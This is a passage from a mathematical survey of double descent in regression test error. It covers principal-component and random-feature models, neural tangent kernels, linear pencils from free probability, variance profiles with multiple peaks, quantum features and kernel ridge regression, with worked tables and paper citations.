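which is the best ridge penalty, here 0.5. The error falls from 4 at k = 0 to about 2.85 at k = 0.87n, and then rises slightly to 3 at k = n. The curve ends there, because Σ̂ has only n nonzero eigenvalues, and the last fit is the minimum-norm interpolator on all the features. There is no peak, and no room for a second descent.

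If we plot the error against d/n instead, the peak can return when k is too large. The variance formula of Gedon and colleagues contains an average of 1/μ over the eigenvalues μ kept beyond the strong ones. This term is zero if k is at most the number of strong directions. But if we keep every component, the fit is unpenalised regression on all the features, with its usual peak at d = n.

Sample eigenvectors have their own weakness, which is that they may miss the strong directions. Suppose that one direction has variance τ and all others have variance one. In the proportional limit, the squared overlap between this direction and the leading sample eigenvector is

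(1 − (d/n)/(τ − 1)²)/(1 + (d/n)/(τ − 1))

if τ > 1 + √(d/n), and zero otherwise. With d = 2n, a direction of variance 5 has an overlap of 0.58, while a direction of variance 2 has none. In the second case, the labels could depend entirely on the strongest direction in the population, and the leading sample component would still be useless for predicting them.

This affects how many components to keep, a question on which statisticians have long disagreed. Some recommend dropping weak components, while others have given examples in which the weak components matter. Green and Romanov show that even when the signal lies entirely in a few strong population directions, it can be best to keep a few sample components, a fixed fraction of them, or all of them, depending on d/n, the noise and the strength of those directions.

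A related peak occurs when engineers reconstruct the state of a large system from a few sensors. In *Origins and mitigation of double descent in reduced order modeling* (Klishin, Kutz and Manohar, 2026), the data are weekly maps of sea surface temperature at 44,219 locations. The model describes each map by the 100 strongest patterns in past data and estimates their coefficients from the sensor readings. In most of the unregularised tests with noisy readings or unmodelled patterns, the error peaked at around 100 sensors. Without measurement noise or unmodelled patterns, 100 or more sensors were enough to reconstruct the maps perfectly. As with random projections, the part of the signal that the model leaves out is enough to cause a peak. An estimator with a ridge-type penalty removed the peak.

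## Fifth case: features from a random neural network layer

Random projections are linear, so every model in the previous case was still a linear function of the original features. The random features model applies a nonlinear function after the projection. It is a neural network with two layers,

f(x) = a₁φ(w₁·x/√d) + … + a_mφ(w_m·x/√d).

Each of the m hidden units has a vector w_j of d random weights, which stay fixed. The activation function φ is often the ReLU, φ(u) = max(u, 0). Training fits only the coefficients a₁, …, a_m, by ridge regression.

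The prediction is nonlinear in x but linear in these coefficients. Once we draw the weights, we compute φ(w_j·x/√d) for every example and collect the results in an n × m matrix F. Training is then linear regression on F, with the interpolation threshold at m = n. As with random projections, the prediction problem stays the same along the whole curve.

### A line plus noise

Suppose the d inputs are uncorrelated with variance one. Then u = w_j·x/√d is close to a standard normal number G, and we can split the activation into its best linear approximation and a remainder:

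φ(u) = μ₀ + μ₁u + remainder,  where μ₀ = E[φ(G)] and μ₁ = E[Gφ(G)].

E stands for the average over G. The remainder has mean zero, is uncorrelated with u, and has variance μ⋆² = E[φ(G)²] − μ₀² − μ₁².

For the ReLU, only positive values of G contribute. By symmetry they account for half of the average of G², so E[Gφ(G)] and E[φ(G)²] are both 1/2. The mean μ₀ is 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399. This gives

μ₁ = 0.5,  μ⋆² = 1/4 − 1/(2π) ≈ 0.091,  μ⋆ ≈ 0.301.

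Gaussian universality now lets us replace the remainder by independent noise:

F → μ₀ + μ₁XWᵀ/√d + μ⋆Z.

The rows of W are the weight vectors, and Z is an n × m matrix of independent standard normal entries. The true remainder is fixed once we know x and w_j, but the weight vectors of different units are nearly perpendicular, so the units' remainders have a correlation of only about 1/d. Mei and Montanari (2020) prove in *The generalization error of random features regression* that the model with independent noise has the same limiting test error as the original. The constant μ₀ does not affect this limit.

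### The test-error curve

Mei and Montanari let n, d and m grow in proportion, with inputs and weights uniformly distributed on a sphere of radius √d. Their formula for the test error contains fifth-degree polynomials in the solution of two coupled equations. When there is no penalty, random projections give the same curve.

Attach to every input a huge number of extra coordinates, each with a tiny variance and no effect on the label. A random combination of them is practically a fresh normal number for each pair of example and hidden unit, which is what Z contains. The random features model is therefore a random projection of inputs whose covariance has d eigenvalues equal to 1 and very many tiny ones. The tiny eigenvalues add up to cd, where

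c = μ⋆²/μ₁²,

which is 0.363 for the ReLU. The degrees of freedom are

df1(κ) = d/(1 + κ) + cd/κ,  df2(κ) = d/(1 + κ)²,

and the rest follows from Bach's formulas for random projections. For a linear target with r² = 4 and σ² = 1, and three examples per input dimension (n = 3d), the ReLU model has these errors:

| m/n | Signal term | Noise term | Excess test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
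| 0.1 | 3.53 | 0.11 | 3.64 |
| 0.34 | 2.67 | 0.52 | 3.19 |
| 0.9 | 6.53 | 9 | 15.5 |
| 1.1 | 5.91 | 10.3 | 16.2 |
| 2 | 0.69 | 1.32 | 2.01 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.61 |
| unlimited | 0.11 | 0.32 | 0.43 |

The error descends twice, and the second descent goes much lower. The first descent, with few hidden units, occurs only if there is enough data for n/d to exceed (1 + c)(1 + σ²/r²), which is 1.7 here. Mei and Montanari prove that both terms decrease strictly with m above the interpolation threshold. But in linear regression with uncorrelated features, the signal term grows as the model gets larger.

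Their limit also restricts what the network can learn. A quadratic function of d inputs has about d²/2 coefficients, far more than the number of examples n when n is proportional to d. The fit therefore recovers only the linear part of the target, and the nonlinear part acts as extra label noise. Mei and Montanari tested this with 300 examples in 100 dimensions. They compared the target x₁ with label noise of variance 0.5 to two noiseless targets, x₁ + (x₁² − 1)/2 and x₁ + x₁x₂/√2, whose nonlinear parts also have variance 0.5. The three error curves nearly coincided.

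### When no penalty is best

If m is much larger than n, the remainders add a multiple of the identity to FFᵀ, as the weak directions did in the second case. A very wide network without a penalty is thus equivalent to ridge regression on the original inputs with λ = cd/n. An explicit penalty adds to this implicit one.

The best penalty for ridge regression on uncorrelated inputs is (d/n)σ²/r². If r²/σ² is above 1/c, the built-in penalty is already too large, and an explicit one only makes the fit worse. Below 1/c, some explicit penalty helps. Mei and Montanari prove that there is such a critical signal-to-noise ratio. As they write it, their formula seems to depend on n/d, but it simplifies to 1/c = μ₁²/μ⋆², or 2.75 for the ReLU. (Two inequalities in their formal statement point the wrong way, but the surrounding text has the right direction.)

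In their plots, the best combination of width and penalty always has m far above n. Above the critical ratio, the best model is therefore a very wide network with a vanishing penalty, which fits the training data almost exactly. In the example above, where r²/σ² = 4, this network has an excess error of 0.433, compared with 0.424 for the best ridge fit to the original inputs and 0.5 for ordinary least squares.

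The theorem assumes a fixed positive penalty as the dimensions grow, and the penalty goes to zero only afterwards. Mei and Montanari conjecture that the exact minimum-norm fit has the same error.

### Which randomness causes the peak

The signal term also diverges at the threshold, even though a linear function of the original inputs fits the noiseless labels perfectly. Mei and Montanari describe this as a divergence of the bias. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *Understanding Double Descent Requires a Fine-Grained Bias-Variance Decomposition*, instead average the predictions over the training inputs X, the random weights W and the label noise ε before computing the bias, then divide the variance among these three sources.

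For any set of sources, we can hold those sources fixed, average the prediction over the others, and measure how much this average varies. Holding only X fixed gives V_X, the part due to the inputs alone. Holding X and W fixed gives a larger number, and after subtracting V_X and V_W we are left with V_XW, the part that requires both. Continuing in this way divides the total variance into seven non-negative parts. Two of them, V_ε and V_Wε, are zero in this model. For the ReLU example, the others are:

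| m/n | Squared bias | V_W | V_X | V_XW | V_Xε | V_XWε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.78 | 0.99 | 0.09 | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.40 |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 5.84 | 0.30 | 8.70 |
| 1.1 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.03 | 5.36 | 0.32 | 10.0 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.32 | 0.11 |
| unlimited | 0.08 | 0 | 0.03 | 0 | 0.32 | 0 |

Adlam and Pennington prove that only V_XW and V_XWε diverge at m = n, and that the bias never increases with width. Since V_XW doesn't involve label noise, the peak appears even without noise, and noise makes it higher.

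Earlier work used a two-way split of the variance that assigns every interaction to one of the sources. If we subtract the variance due to the data first, the diverging remainder looks like an effect of the random weights, and if we subtract the variance due to the weights first, it looks like an effect of the data. Both descriptions are arithmetically correct, but neither source produces the peak by itself.

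Averaging over either the random weights or the training data therefore removes the peak. Averaging k networks trained on the same data divides every part of the error that involves W by k. At m = 1.1n, averaging ten networks lowers the error from 16.2 to 2.0, and averaging very many lowers it to 0.43, the error of a single network of unlimited width. Averaging over ten independent data sets with the same weights gives 2.1.

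For a fixed number of fits, the best ratio of data sets to weight draws is (V_X + V_Xε)/V_W. In the example, this ratio gives about five weight draws per data set at m = 0.34n and nine data sets per weight draw at m = 10n.

### Test inputs from a different distribution

Tripuraneni, Adlam and Pennington (2021), in *Covariate Shift in High-Dimensional Random Feature Regression*, let the test inputs have a different covariance from the training inputs but keep the relation between inputs and labels the same. They call a shift hard if it moves variance from strong directions of the training data to weak ones. If the total variance stays the same, a hard shift always increases the bias, and it also increases the test error unless the label noise is large.

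One motivation was that image classifiers that improved by one percentage point on the standard CIFAR-10 test set tended to improve by 1.7 points on a newly collected test set. The random features model produces a similar linear relation. Without a penalty and above the threshold, the excess error has the same form as for random projections, A + B · n/(m − n), and only A and B depend on the test covariance. If we vary the width and plot the error on shifted inputs against the error on ordinary ones, the points therefore lie on a line. For a hard shift with the same total variance, the line's slope is above 1, so widening the network lowers the error on shifted inputs by more than the error on ordinary ones, and the gap between them shrinks. The relation is only approximate with a penalty, and it fails below the threshold.

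In the wide limit, Tripuraneni and colleagues find that the best penalty doesn't depend on the shift. For narrower networks, it matters which distribution we use to tune the penalty. In their calculations, tuning on the shifted distribution removed the peak in the error on shifted inputs, while tuning on the training distribution left a peak.

### Training both layers

The random features model leaves the first layer untrained. Adlam and Pennington (2020), in *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, study an approximation to training both layers. When the parameters change only slightly, the network's output is nearly linear in them, and the feature vector is the output's gradient with respect to the parameters at the starting point. The neural tangent kernel of two inputs is the dot product of their gradients. Gradient descent on a very wide network behaves like regression with this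 kernel.

The coefficients a_j contribute FFᵀ/m to the n × n kernel matrix, as in the random features model. The contribution of the first-layer weights simplifies in high dimensions to a multiple of the identity plus a multiple of XXᵀ, so with a ridge penalty included the matrix has the form

K = αI + βXXᵀ/d + FFᵀ/m.

The scalar transforms don't work for this matrix. X appears both in the second term and inside F, so the terms are not free, and the R-transform's rule for sums doesn't apply. K isn't a product of free matrices either. The test error also contains traces such as tr(XXᵀK⁻¹), which depend on how the eigenvectors of K and XXᵀ are related. For the plain random features model, we avoided the problem by treating the noise as part of a random projection, which made everything one product of free matrices. We can't do that here because XXᵀ is a separate term.

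### Linear pencils

The solution is to replace a complicated expression in small matrices with the inverse of a larger, simpler matrix. Take the resolvent R = (XᵀX/n + λI)⁻¹ with Σ = I. To find v = Rb for a given vector b, we have to solve an equation in which X appears twice. If we introduce a new unknown p for the intermediate product Xv/√n, X appears only once in each equation:

p − Xv/√n = 0,

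Xᵀp/√n + λv = b.

With a semicolon between the two rows of blocks, the matrix of this system is

L = [ I, −X/√n ; Xᵀ/√n, λI ].

L is a linear pencil for R, meaning that its entries are linear in X and the lower-right block of L⁻¹ is R. Every expression built from sums, products and inverses has a pencil, because we can introduce a new unknown for each intermediate step.

Operator-valued free probability works with one average for each block instead of a single average τ for the whole matrix. Let g₁ and g₂ be the average diagonal entries of the upper-left and lower-right blocks of L⁻¹. Split L into its mean L₀, which has I and λI on the diagonal, and its random part N. We expand L⁻¹ in powers of N and average. Only pairings without crossings survive, so between a factor N and its partner we can replace everything by the block averages. If G is the block-diagonal matrix with blocks g₁I and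 g₂I, summing the series gives

(L₀ − E[NGN]) G = I.

The average E[NGN] is easy to compute, since N contains X only once in each block. Its upper-left block is −g₂ times the mean of XXᵀ/n, which is (d/n)I, and its lower-right block is −g₁ times the mean of XᵀX/n, which is I. The matrix equation therefore reduces to two equations for two numbers:

g₁ = 1/(1 + (d/n)g₂),  g₂ = 1/(λ + g₁).

For d = 2n and λ = 1, the solution is g₁ = 0.414 and g₂ = 0.707, where g₂ matches the average eigenvalue of R found earlier. The effective ridge is κ = λ/g₁ = 2.414.

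The method is more useful when one random matrix appears in several blocks. Adlam and Pennington write K⁻¹ as a block of the inverse of a 4 × 4 pencil that contains X or its transpose three times. E[NGN] then includes products of different blocks that contain the same X, which accounts for the shared randomness. The calculation gives two polynomial equations for tr(K⁻¹) and tr(XXᵀK⁻¹), and the test error follows from these traces and their derivatives.

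### Triple descent

A network with m hidden units has p = m(d + 1) parameters. The first-layer part of the kernel matrix has rank at most md, and the second-layer part has rank at most m. This suggests two places where the test error might peak:

- near p = n, where the whole network can first fit the data exactly;
- near m = n, where the second layer could do so by itself. The number of parameters there is about nd, which grows like n² in the proportional limit.

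With n = 24,000 examples and 3,000 inputs, as in one of Adlam and Pennington's experiments, the number of parameters p equals n at 8 hidden units. The number of hidden units m equals n at 24,000, where the network has about 72 million parameters. In their simulations of kernel regression, the test error rose sharply near p = n, fell, and formed a smaller bump near m = n before its final descent.

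The bump is smaller because the first-layer part of the kernel contains a multiple of the identity, which acts as a ridge penalty. For the ReLU, this multiple is v/4, where v is the variance of the initial second-layer weights. As v shrinks, the bump grows into a sharp peak like that of the random features model.

The exact formulas apply only when m is proportional to n, so they cover the bump but not the peak at p = n. The evidence for that peak is the rank argument and the simulations. The test error of a ReLU network trained by gradient descent on 6,000 examples also had both the bump and the peak. It differed from the kernel prediction, as expected, because the kernel changes during training unless the network's width is much larger than the number of examples. Infinite width often gave the lowest error, but in one experiment with strong label noise, the error was lowest between the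 bump and the peak.

### Proof and automation

The fixed-point equation for a pencil is a form of the Dyson equation from physics. Standard theorems about this equation assume that the spectral parameter, which corresponds to −λ here, appears along the whole diagonal. In a pencil it appears in only some blocks; in the example above, the upper-left block is I, without λ.

Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette (2023), in *Dyson Equation for Correlated Linearizations and Test Error of Random Features Regression*, add a small imaginary number iτ to every diagonal entry, apply the standard theory, and let τ go to zero. They prove that the equation has exactly one admissible solution, even when the blocks are correlated. This solution is a deterministic equivalent only if small changes in the equation change the solution only slightly. No simple general test for this exists, so each new pencil needs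 its own proof.

Latourelle-Vigeant and Paquette give this proof for random features regression. They hold the training and test data fixed, so that only the weights are random, and assume that the largest singular values of the feature matrices stay bounded on average. Their theorem confirms an earlier conjecture about the test error in this setting. It also implies that the nonlinear features can be replaced by Gaussian ones with the same covariance, and their experiments on real data sets are consistent with this.

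Fisher and colleagues also use pencils, together with the replica method, a non-rigorous technique from statistical physics, to analyze random features trained on both the values and the gradients of a target function. The gradient data move the interpolation threshold because each example supplies more numbers to fit. Gradient data help mostly below the threshold, and they don't improve very wide networks' predictions of function values.

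The algebra grows quickly with the size of the pencil. For ridge regression with a general covariance, the signal term alone needs a 9 × 9 block matrix. *auto-fpt* (Subramonian and Dohmatob, 2025) presents a Python program that does this algebra symbolically. Given a pencil, which another program can construct, it separates the fixed and random blocks, computes the counterpart of E[NGN], inverts the resulting matrix, and collects equations until every unknown has one. It also removes duplicates, which are common because different blocks often have the same trace.

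The program reproduced several known results:

- the two equations for g₁ and g₂ above, and with them the Marchenko–Pastur law;
- the ridge regression error in terms of κ and df2, in the same form as Bach's;
- the resolvent of a sum of sample covariance matrices from groups with different population covariances;
- Adlam and Pennington's two polynomial equations for random features, after Subramonian and Dohmatob eliminated variables from the six equations it produced.

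The current version requires Gaussian matrices with independent entries. It also requires the fixed matrices to commute, so for the signal term in ridge regression, the covariance of the true coefficients must share its eigenvectors with Σ.

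## Sixth case: designs that produce several peaks

The triple descent of the neural tangent kernel comes from the network's two layers. The test-error curve of ordinary linear regression can also have several peaks, which can come from widely spaced eigenvalues of Σ, differences between the examples, or noise in the features.

### Eigenvalues on separate scales

In this example, the features have 10 directions of variance 1, 100 of variance 0.01 and 10,000 of variance 0.00001. The features stay fixed as n increases. There is no label noise, so the excess error of the minimum-norm fit is the signal term alone, Aκ² Σᵢ sᵢθᵢ²/(sᵢ + κ)².

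As n grows, κ falls below one group of eigenvalues after another, and the fit learns the groups from strongest to weakest. Atanasov and colleagues found that unrecovered signal acts as label noise. This noise can give the strong directions their own interpolation peak.

Consider κ near the variance s of a group of m directions. Let K be the number of stronger directions and T the total variance of all the weaker ones. The stronger directions have recovered fractions close to 1, and a weaker direction of variance s′ has a fraction of about s′/κ. The equation df1(κ) = n becomes

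n ≈ K + ms/(s + κ) + T/κ.

Multiplying by κ/n turns this into the equation for a ridge fit to the K + m stronger directions with λ = T/n. As in the second case, the weaker groups also act as a penalty, and here that penalty limits the peak.

To locate the peak, neglect K and write τ = T/(ms). The amplification factor A is largest where n/df2 is smallest, and

n/df2 ≈ 1 + 2τ + (1 + τ)κ/s + τs/κ.

The last two terms have a constant product, so their sum is smallest when they are equal. This gives κ = s√(τ/(1 + τ)), and then

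n = m + T/s,  A = ½(1 + √(1 + 1/τ)).

For the strongest group the peak is at n ≈ 11.1. For the middle group we add K = 10 and get 120. The full equation puts the two maxima of A at about 11.6 and 115. The table uses the full equation and a signal of total variance 1:

| n | κ | A | Error, signal split equally between groups | Error, signal all in the weakest group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1 | 1 | 1 |
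| 5 | 1.38 | 1.55 | 1.20 | 1.55 |
| 10 | 0.386 | 2.11 | 1.43 | 2.11 |
| 35 | 0.035 | 1.70 | 0.91 | 1.70 |
| 64 | 0.012 | 1.92 | 0.83 | 1.92 |
| 110 | 0.0037 | 2.36 | 0.84 | 2.34 |
| 1,000 | 0.00010 | 1.23 | 0.34 | 1.02 |
| 5,000 | 0.000010 | 2.00 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| 10,110 | 0 | infinite | 0 | 0 |

(Ten examples are too few for the formulas to be accurate, but multiplying n and the size of every group by 100 leaves the table's errors unchanged.)

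Without label noise, the test error has two peaks, one at each of the first two groups. It has no peak at n = 10,110 because no unlearned signal remains to act as noise. Label noise adds σ²(A − 1) to the error, which creates an infinite third peak at n = 10,110. The first two peaks are low because each group has only about ten times the total variance of everything weaker. A ratio of 1,000 would raise A to about 16.

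With an equal split, the second peak is barely visible. If the coefficients have no special relation to Σ, there are no peaks without label noise. The signal term is then r²κn/d, and κn is the sum of sκ/(s + κ) over the eigenvalues, which falls whenever κ does. So without noise, separate scales produce several peaks only if the weak directions carry more of the signal than randomly oriented coefficients would give them. Huang and colleagues credit Mel and Ganguli (2021) with deriving this kind of multiple descent for scales aligned with the target.

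### One unknown for each example or feature

So far, all training examples have had the same covariance. In a variance profile, the entries of X are independent, but the entry for example i and feature j has its own variance v_ij. Data pooled from different hospitals or instruments could have this structure.

The leave-one-out argument needs one change. The number qᵢ, which measures how strongly example i pulls the fit towards itself, still settles near a fixed value, but the value now depends on i. Writing R_j for the limit of the j-th diagonal entry of the resolvent, we have

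qᵢ = (1/n) Σ_j v_ij R_j,  R_j = 1/(λ + (1/n) Σᵢ v_ij/(1 + qᵢ)).

These are n + d equations. Substituting one set into the other leaves one unknown for each example or one for each feature. The effective ridge also becomes a list. For feature j it is

κ_j = λ · Σᵢ v_ij / Σᵢ (v_ij/(1 + qᵢ)),

so a feature that varies mainly in strongly pulling examples has a larger effective ridge.

*High-dimensional analysis of ridge regression for non-identically distributed data* derives the test error from these equations for random coefficients with equal variance. If all rows of the profile have the same sum and all columns have the same sum, every qᵢ is equal and the test error follows the ordinary double descent curve, however uneven the individual variances are. The best penalty is (d/n)σ²/r² for every profile. The predictions matched simulations, even when the variances came from the pixels of a photograph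 of Berlin.

Another profile produced a triple descent in the test error. A quarter of the examples had variance 1 on three quarters of the features and 0.0005 on the rest, and the other examples had the reverse. A profile that grows with the sixth power of the distance from the diagonal produced a quadruple descent. The paper doesn't derive the number of peaks, but the first of these profiles is nearly two separate regressions. If the 0.0005 were zero, n/4 examples would determine 3d/4 coefficients and 3n/4 examples the other d/4, with thresholds at d = n/3 and d = 3n. In the simulations, the smallest nonzero eigenvalue of Σ̂ stayed close to zero for d/n between 0.25 and 3, which is nearly the range between those thresholds.

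*High-dimensional ridge regression with random features for non-identically distributed data* (Dabo and Bigot, 2026) extends the analysis to a random neural network layer. Dabo and Bigot first replace the nonlinear features with a linear part plus independent noise, as in the fifth case. Ordinary free probability isn't enough to justify this step, because it only covers traces of matrix products, such as Σ A_ij B_jk C_ki, where the indices form a closed loop. Applying an activation function to each entry, or giving each entry its own variance, leads to sums whose indices form other graphs. Traffic probability extends free probability to these sums. Dabo and Bigot then use operator-valued free probability, with diagonal matrices in place of scalar averages, which again gives one unknown for each row or column.

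Dabo and Bigot computed the variance of each pixel for each of the ten digits in MNIST, a set of 60,000 images of handwritten digits. They simulated 300 normal inputs with these variances, ignoring correlations between pixels, and used a cubic activation. The error had a single peak, at about 300 hidden units, so large differences between examples don't necessarily create extra peaks. The peak was sharper for smaller penalties.

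### The pattern of zeros

Huang and colleagues show how the variance profile determines where the noise term of a nearly unpenalised fit can be infinite. If all the variances lie between two fixed positive bounds, the noise term is infinite only at d = n, so any other peaks must be finite. The correlated time series of the third case satisfy this condition, since after a rotation their profile is a product of two positive factors. If some variances are exactly zero, the noise term can be infinite at several sizes, which depend only on the positions of the zeros.

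We can find these sizes from a bipartite graph with one point for each example and one for each feature. A line connects an example to a feature if their entry in X has positive variance. A matching is a set of lines that share no points, and a maximum matching has as many lines as possible. For normal entries, the number of lines in a maximum matching equals the rank of X.

Here is a small pattern with four examples and up to six features, where × marks variance 1:

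| Example | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | × | × | × | × | 0 | 0 |
| B | × | × | × | × | 0 | 0 |
| C | × | 0 | 0 | 0 | × | × |
| D | × | 0 | 0 | 0 | × | × |

With the first four features, examples A and B can pair with two of features 2, 3 and 4, and C can pair with feature 1. D has only feature 1, so it is left without a partner, and a maximum matching has three pairs. Such a matching always includes feature 1 but can leave out any one of features 2, 3 and 4.

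Huang and colleagues prove that, as the penalty goes to zero, the fit fails to fully recover a feature's coefficient exactly when at least one maximum matching leaves that feature out. We can find the peaks by removing all such features, along with every example that uses any of them. The noise term is infinite if some group of q remaining features appears in only q of the remaining examples, and finite otherwise.

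With four features, only feature 1 and examples C and D remain. Two examples are enough for one feature, so there is no peak, even though d = n. The next table adds the features one at a time. Its noise terms are for a large design in which each example and each feature in the pattern stands for a large group, and all groups are the same size. The test inputs have the same mix of patterns as the training inputs.

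| Features used | Pairs in a maximum matching | Features it can leave out | Noise term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | none | 0.33σ² |
| 1–2 | 2 | none | 1.25σ² |
| 1–3 | 3 | none | infinite |
| 1–4 | 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 3σ² |
| 1–5 | 4 | 2, 3, 4 | infinite |
| 1–6 | 4 | all | 2.36σ² |

With three features, the coefficients of features 2 and 3 depend on only two examples, A and B, so this part of the regression is at an interpolation threshold. With four or more features, the model can fit A and B exactly whatever the coefficient of feature 1 is, so they no longer help to determine that coefficient. With five features, C and D alone therefore determine the coefficients of features 1 and 5, which is a second threshold. The test error peaks at d/n = 0.75 and 1.25.

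The value of 3σ² at d = n follows from the formulas for uncorrelated features. C and D estimate feature 1 with two examples for each coefficient, which contributes σ². This error adds to the noise in the fit of A and B, doubling its variance to 2σ². That fit has three features for every two examples, which doubles the variance again to 4σ², but its features vary in only half of the test inputs, so it contributes 2σ².

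Standard software finds the removable features quickly, even for large designs. The theorem allows the penalty λ to shrink slowly to zero as n grows, but it doesn't cover λ = 0. Huang and colleagues also leave open what happens when very small variances replace the zeros.

### Testing the rule

In the main simulation of Huang and colleagues, half of the examples varied in one subspace and half in another. Of all directions, a fraction 0.45 belonged only to the first group, 0.10 to both groups and ρ only to the second. The rule predicts one peak at d/n = 10/9, where the number of directions belonging only to the first group equals its number of examples, n/2, and another at 1/(2(ρ + 0.10)). The peaks moved as predicted and merged at ρ = 0.35. Replacing the normal entries with heavy-tailed ones, whose third moment is infinite, made almost no difference.

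As a control, they used three groups whose covariances were all positive definite but had different eigenvectors. The only peak was at d = n. They conjecture that this holds in general, but their proof requires the covariances to share eigenvectors.

Data augmentation, which adds randomly altered copies of the training examples, can also create zeros. Huang and colleagues took 100 examples and made five copies of each, randomly permuting the features within blocks of two or three and drawing new label noise for each copy. Augmentation increased the number of peaks from one to two or more.

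Permuting a block doesn't change its average, so five copies of an example give only one observation of each average, but they do give new observations of the differences within a block. After a rotation, each original example becomes one row that contains both averages and differences and four rows that contain only differences. For blocks of two and n original examples, the rule gives peaks at d = 2n, where the number of averages (d/2) equals the number of rows that contain them (n), and at d = 8n, where the number of differences (d/2) equals the number of rows that contain only differences (4n). It gives no peak at d = 5n, where the number of features equals the total number of rows. This calculation treats the copies as jointly normal, although permuted copies are not.

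Synthetic data can have the same effect. The team pooled 9,920 real gene-expression profiles with 9,920 profiles from a generative network. The network's last hidden layer had 1,024 units, so the generated profiles varied in at most 1,024 directions. With 6,144 features and simulated labels, the test error had two peaks as the number of training examples varied. The design doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions exactly, but the result suggests that mixing real data with less varied synthetic data can make a model worse at some sample sizes.

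### Random Fourier matrices

In the Fourier model of the first case, the fit uses n random rows and d random columns of the D × D Fourier matrix. The entries of this design aren't independent, so the Marchenko–Pastur law doesn't apply. Xu and colleagues use a law that Farrell found for random submatrices of this matrix.

Free probability gives the same law. Choosing rows and choosing columns are both projections, of relative rank n/D and d/D, and the Fourier matrix rotates one relative to the other. If we treat them as free, the S-transforms multiply:

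S(t) = (1 + t)² / ((n/D + t)(d/D + t)).

Solving for the eigenvalue transform reproduces Farrell's formula. The nonzero eigenvalues below 1 lie between

(√(n/D · (1 − d/D)) ± √(d/D · (1 − n/D)))².

They never exceed 1, because the full Fourier matrix, suitably scaled, preserves lengths. The lower edge touches zero only at d = n, so there is one peak. For d > n, the noise term is

σ²(1 − n/D) · n/(d − n),

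which is smaller than for normal features by the factor 1 − n/D. Xu and colleagues checked their formulas at D = 512 and D = 1,024, averaging over 50 random choices of rows and columns, and the simulations agreed closely.

### Quantum features

In quantum linear regression, a device measures each input state, and the probabilities of the d possible outcomes are the features. We can only estimate these probabilities by repeating the measurement, and each repetition is called a shot. Lo Monaco, Lorenzo and colleagues (2026), in *Triple descent in quantum linear regression*, show that the sampling noise in these estimates can add a second peak to the test-error curve.

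We can describe each state of an h-level quantum system with h² real numbers, and every outcome probability is a linear function of these numbers. The exact feature matrix therefore has rank at most h², however many outcomes the measurement has. We take n > h² training states and increase d.

One peak is at d = h², where the measurement first provides enough information to reconstruct any state. For random measurements, the Marchenko–Pastur law still holds, but with the ratio h²/d, the number of state parameters per outcome, instead of d/n. Near d = h², the measurement barely responds to some changes in the state. Fitting these changes requires large weights, which amplify the shot noise in the test measurements. Above the threshold, the resulting variance is proportional to d/(d − h²). More shots at test time reduce this variance. Fewer shots during training also lower the peak, because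 noise in the training features acts like a ridge penalty.

The other peak is at d = n. Exact probabilities would span only h² directions, but shot noise in the training data fills the rest. The part of the feature matrix that consists only of noise becomes square at d = n, and some of its singular values are close to zero. The fit gives these noise features large weights, which also distort the fit to the real features. Taking more shots per training state shrinks the noise but doesn't remove the peak. The peak's contribution to the test variance actually grows with the number of shots before levelling off. A ridge penalty lowers the peak, but it disappears only if the training probabilities are exact.

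Kamisoyama and colleagues assume exact features in their quantum kernel model, so they find only one peak, near the point where the number of linearly independent features (at most 4^q for q qubits) equals the number of training examples. Their features have unequal variances, so the general equivalent with κ and Σ replaces the Marchenko–Pastur law for uncorrelated features. According to Lo Monaco and colleagues, treating quantum features as exactly known misses the peak from shot noise and overestimates the peak at d = h².

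## Seventh case: kernels and power-law spectra

Kernel regression is linear regression on a list of features that can be infinitely long. A kernel K(u, v) is the dot product of the feature vectors of two inputs u and v. We can make predictions with the ridge solution θ̂_λ = Xᵀ(XXᵀ + nλI)⁻¹y without computing the features, because the entries of XXᵀ are kernel values for pairs of training inputs, and the dot products of a new input's feature vector with the rows of X are kernel values too.

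To find the covariance of the features, we write the kernel as

K(u, v) = s₁ψ₁(u)ψ₁(v) + s₂ψ₂(u)ψ₂(v) + …,

where each function ψᵢ has mean square one over the distribution of inputs, and the product of any two different ones averages to zero. The features are √sᵢ ψᵢ(u), and Σ is diagonal with entries sᵢ. For most common kernels the list never ends. The ratio d/n is then infinite at every sample size, the model can always fit the training data exactly, and there is no threshold to cross, so the proportional limit doesn't apply. But the equation λ = κ(1 − df1(κ)/n) doesn't contain d, and df1(κ) is at most tr(Σ)/κ, which is finite if the total variance is. As n grows, the features and the target stay the same, so the whole curve belongs to one prediction problem.

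### Theorems without a dimension

The leave-one-out argument used a large d to show that every qᵢ is close to the same number. With infinitely many features, the averaging is over the directions that the fit resolves. There are about df1(κ) of these, which is n for an exact fit. Cheng and Montanari turn this idea into a theorem under three main conditions:

- After rescaling to variance one, the features are independent with tails no heavier than Gaussian, or they satisfy convex concentration. This means that any convex function of them that changes no faster than its argument stays close to its mean.
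- For every k up to n, the eigenvalues from the k-th onwards add up to at most a fixed multiple of the k-th. The multiple can depend on n. For eigenvalues k^(−a) with a > 1, it is about n/(a − 1).
- The target is smooth, in the sense that Σᵢ θᵢ²/sᵢ is finite.

Misiakiewicz and Saeed (2024), in *A non-asymptotic theory of Kernel Ridge Regression*, restate the resulting accuracy. Up to logarithmic factors, the signal term equals its formula times 1 + O(n^(−1/2)), and the noise term equals its formula times 1 + O(1/n).

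They also point out that the conditions are narrow. Most kernels on a sphere have features that are polynomials in the inputs, and these features are dependent and heavy-tailed. The smoothness condition also excludes most targets. Without a penalty, κ is at most tr(Σ)/n by Bach's bound, so the signal term before amplification is at most κ² Σᵢ θᵢ²/sᵢ, which is of order 1/n². The theorem therefore covers only targets for which this term shrinks at least as fast as 1/n².

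Misiakiewicz and Saeed allow any target with finite variance and split the features into a strong group and a weak group. Quadratic forms in the strong features must stay near their means, but with heavier tails than before. The weak features must add nearly a multiple of the identity to XXᵀ. Up to logarithms and a factor that depends on the penalty, the relative error of the predicted test error is then at most

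φ/√n + √(n/ρ).

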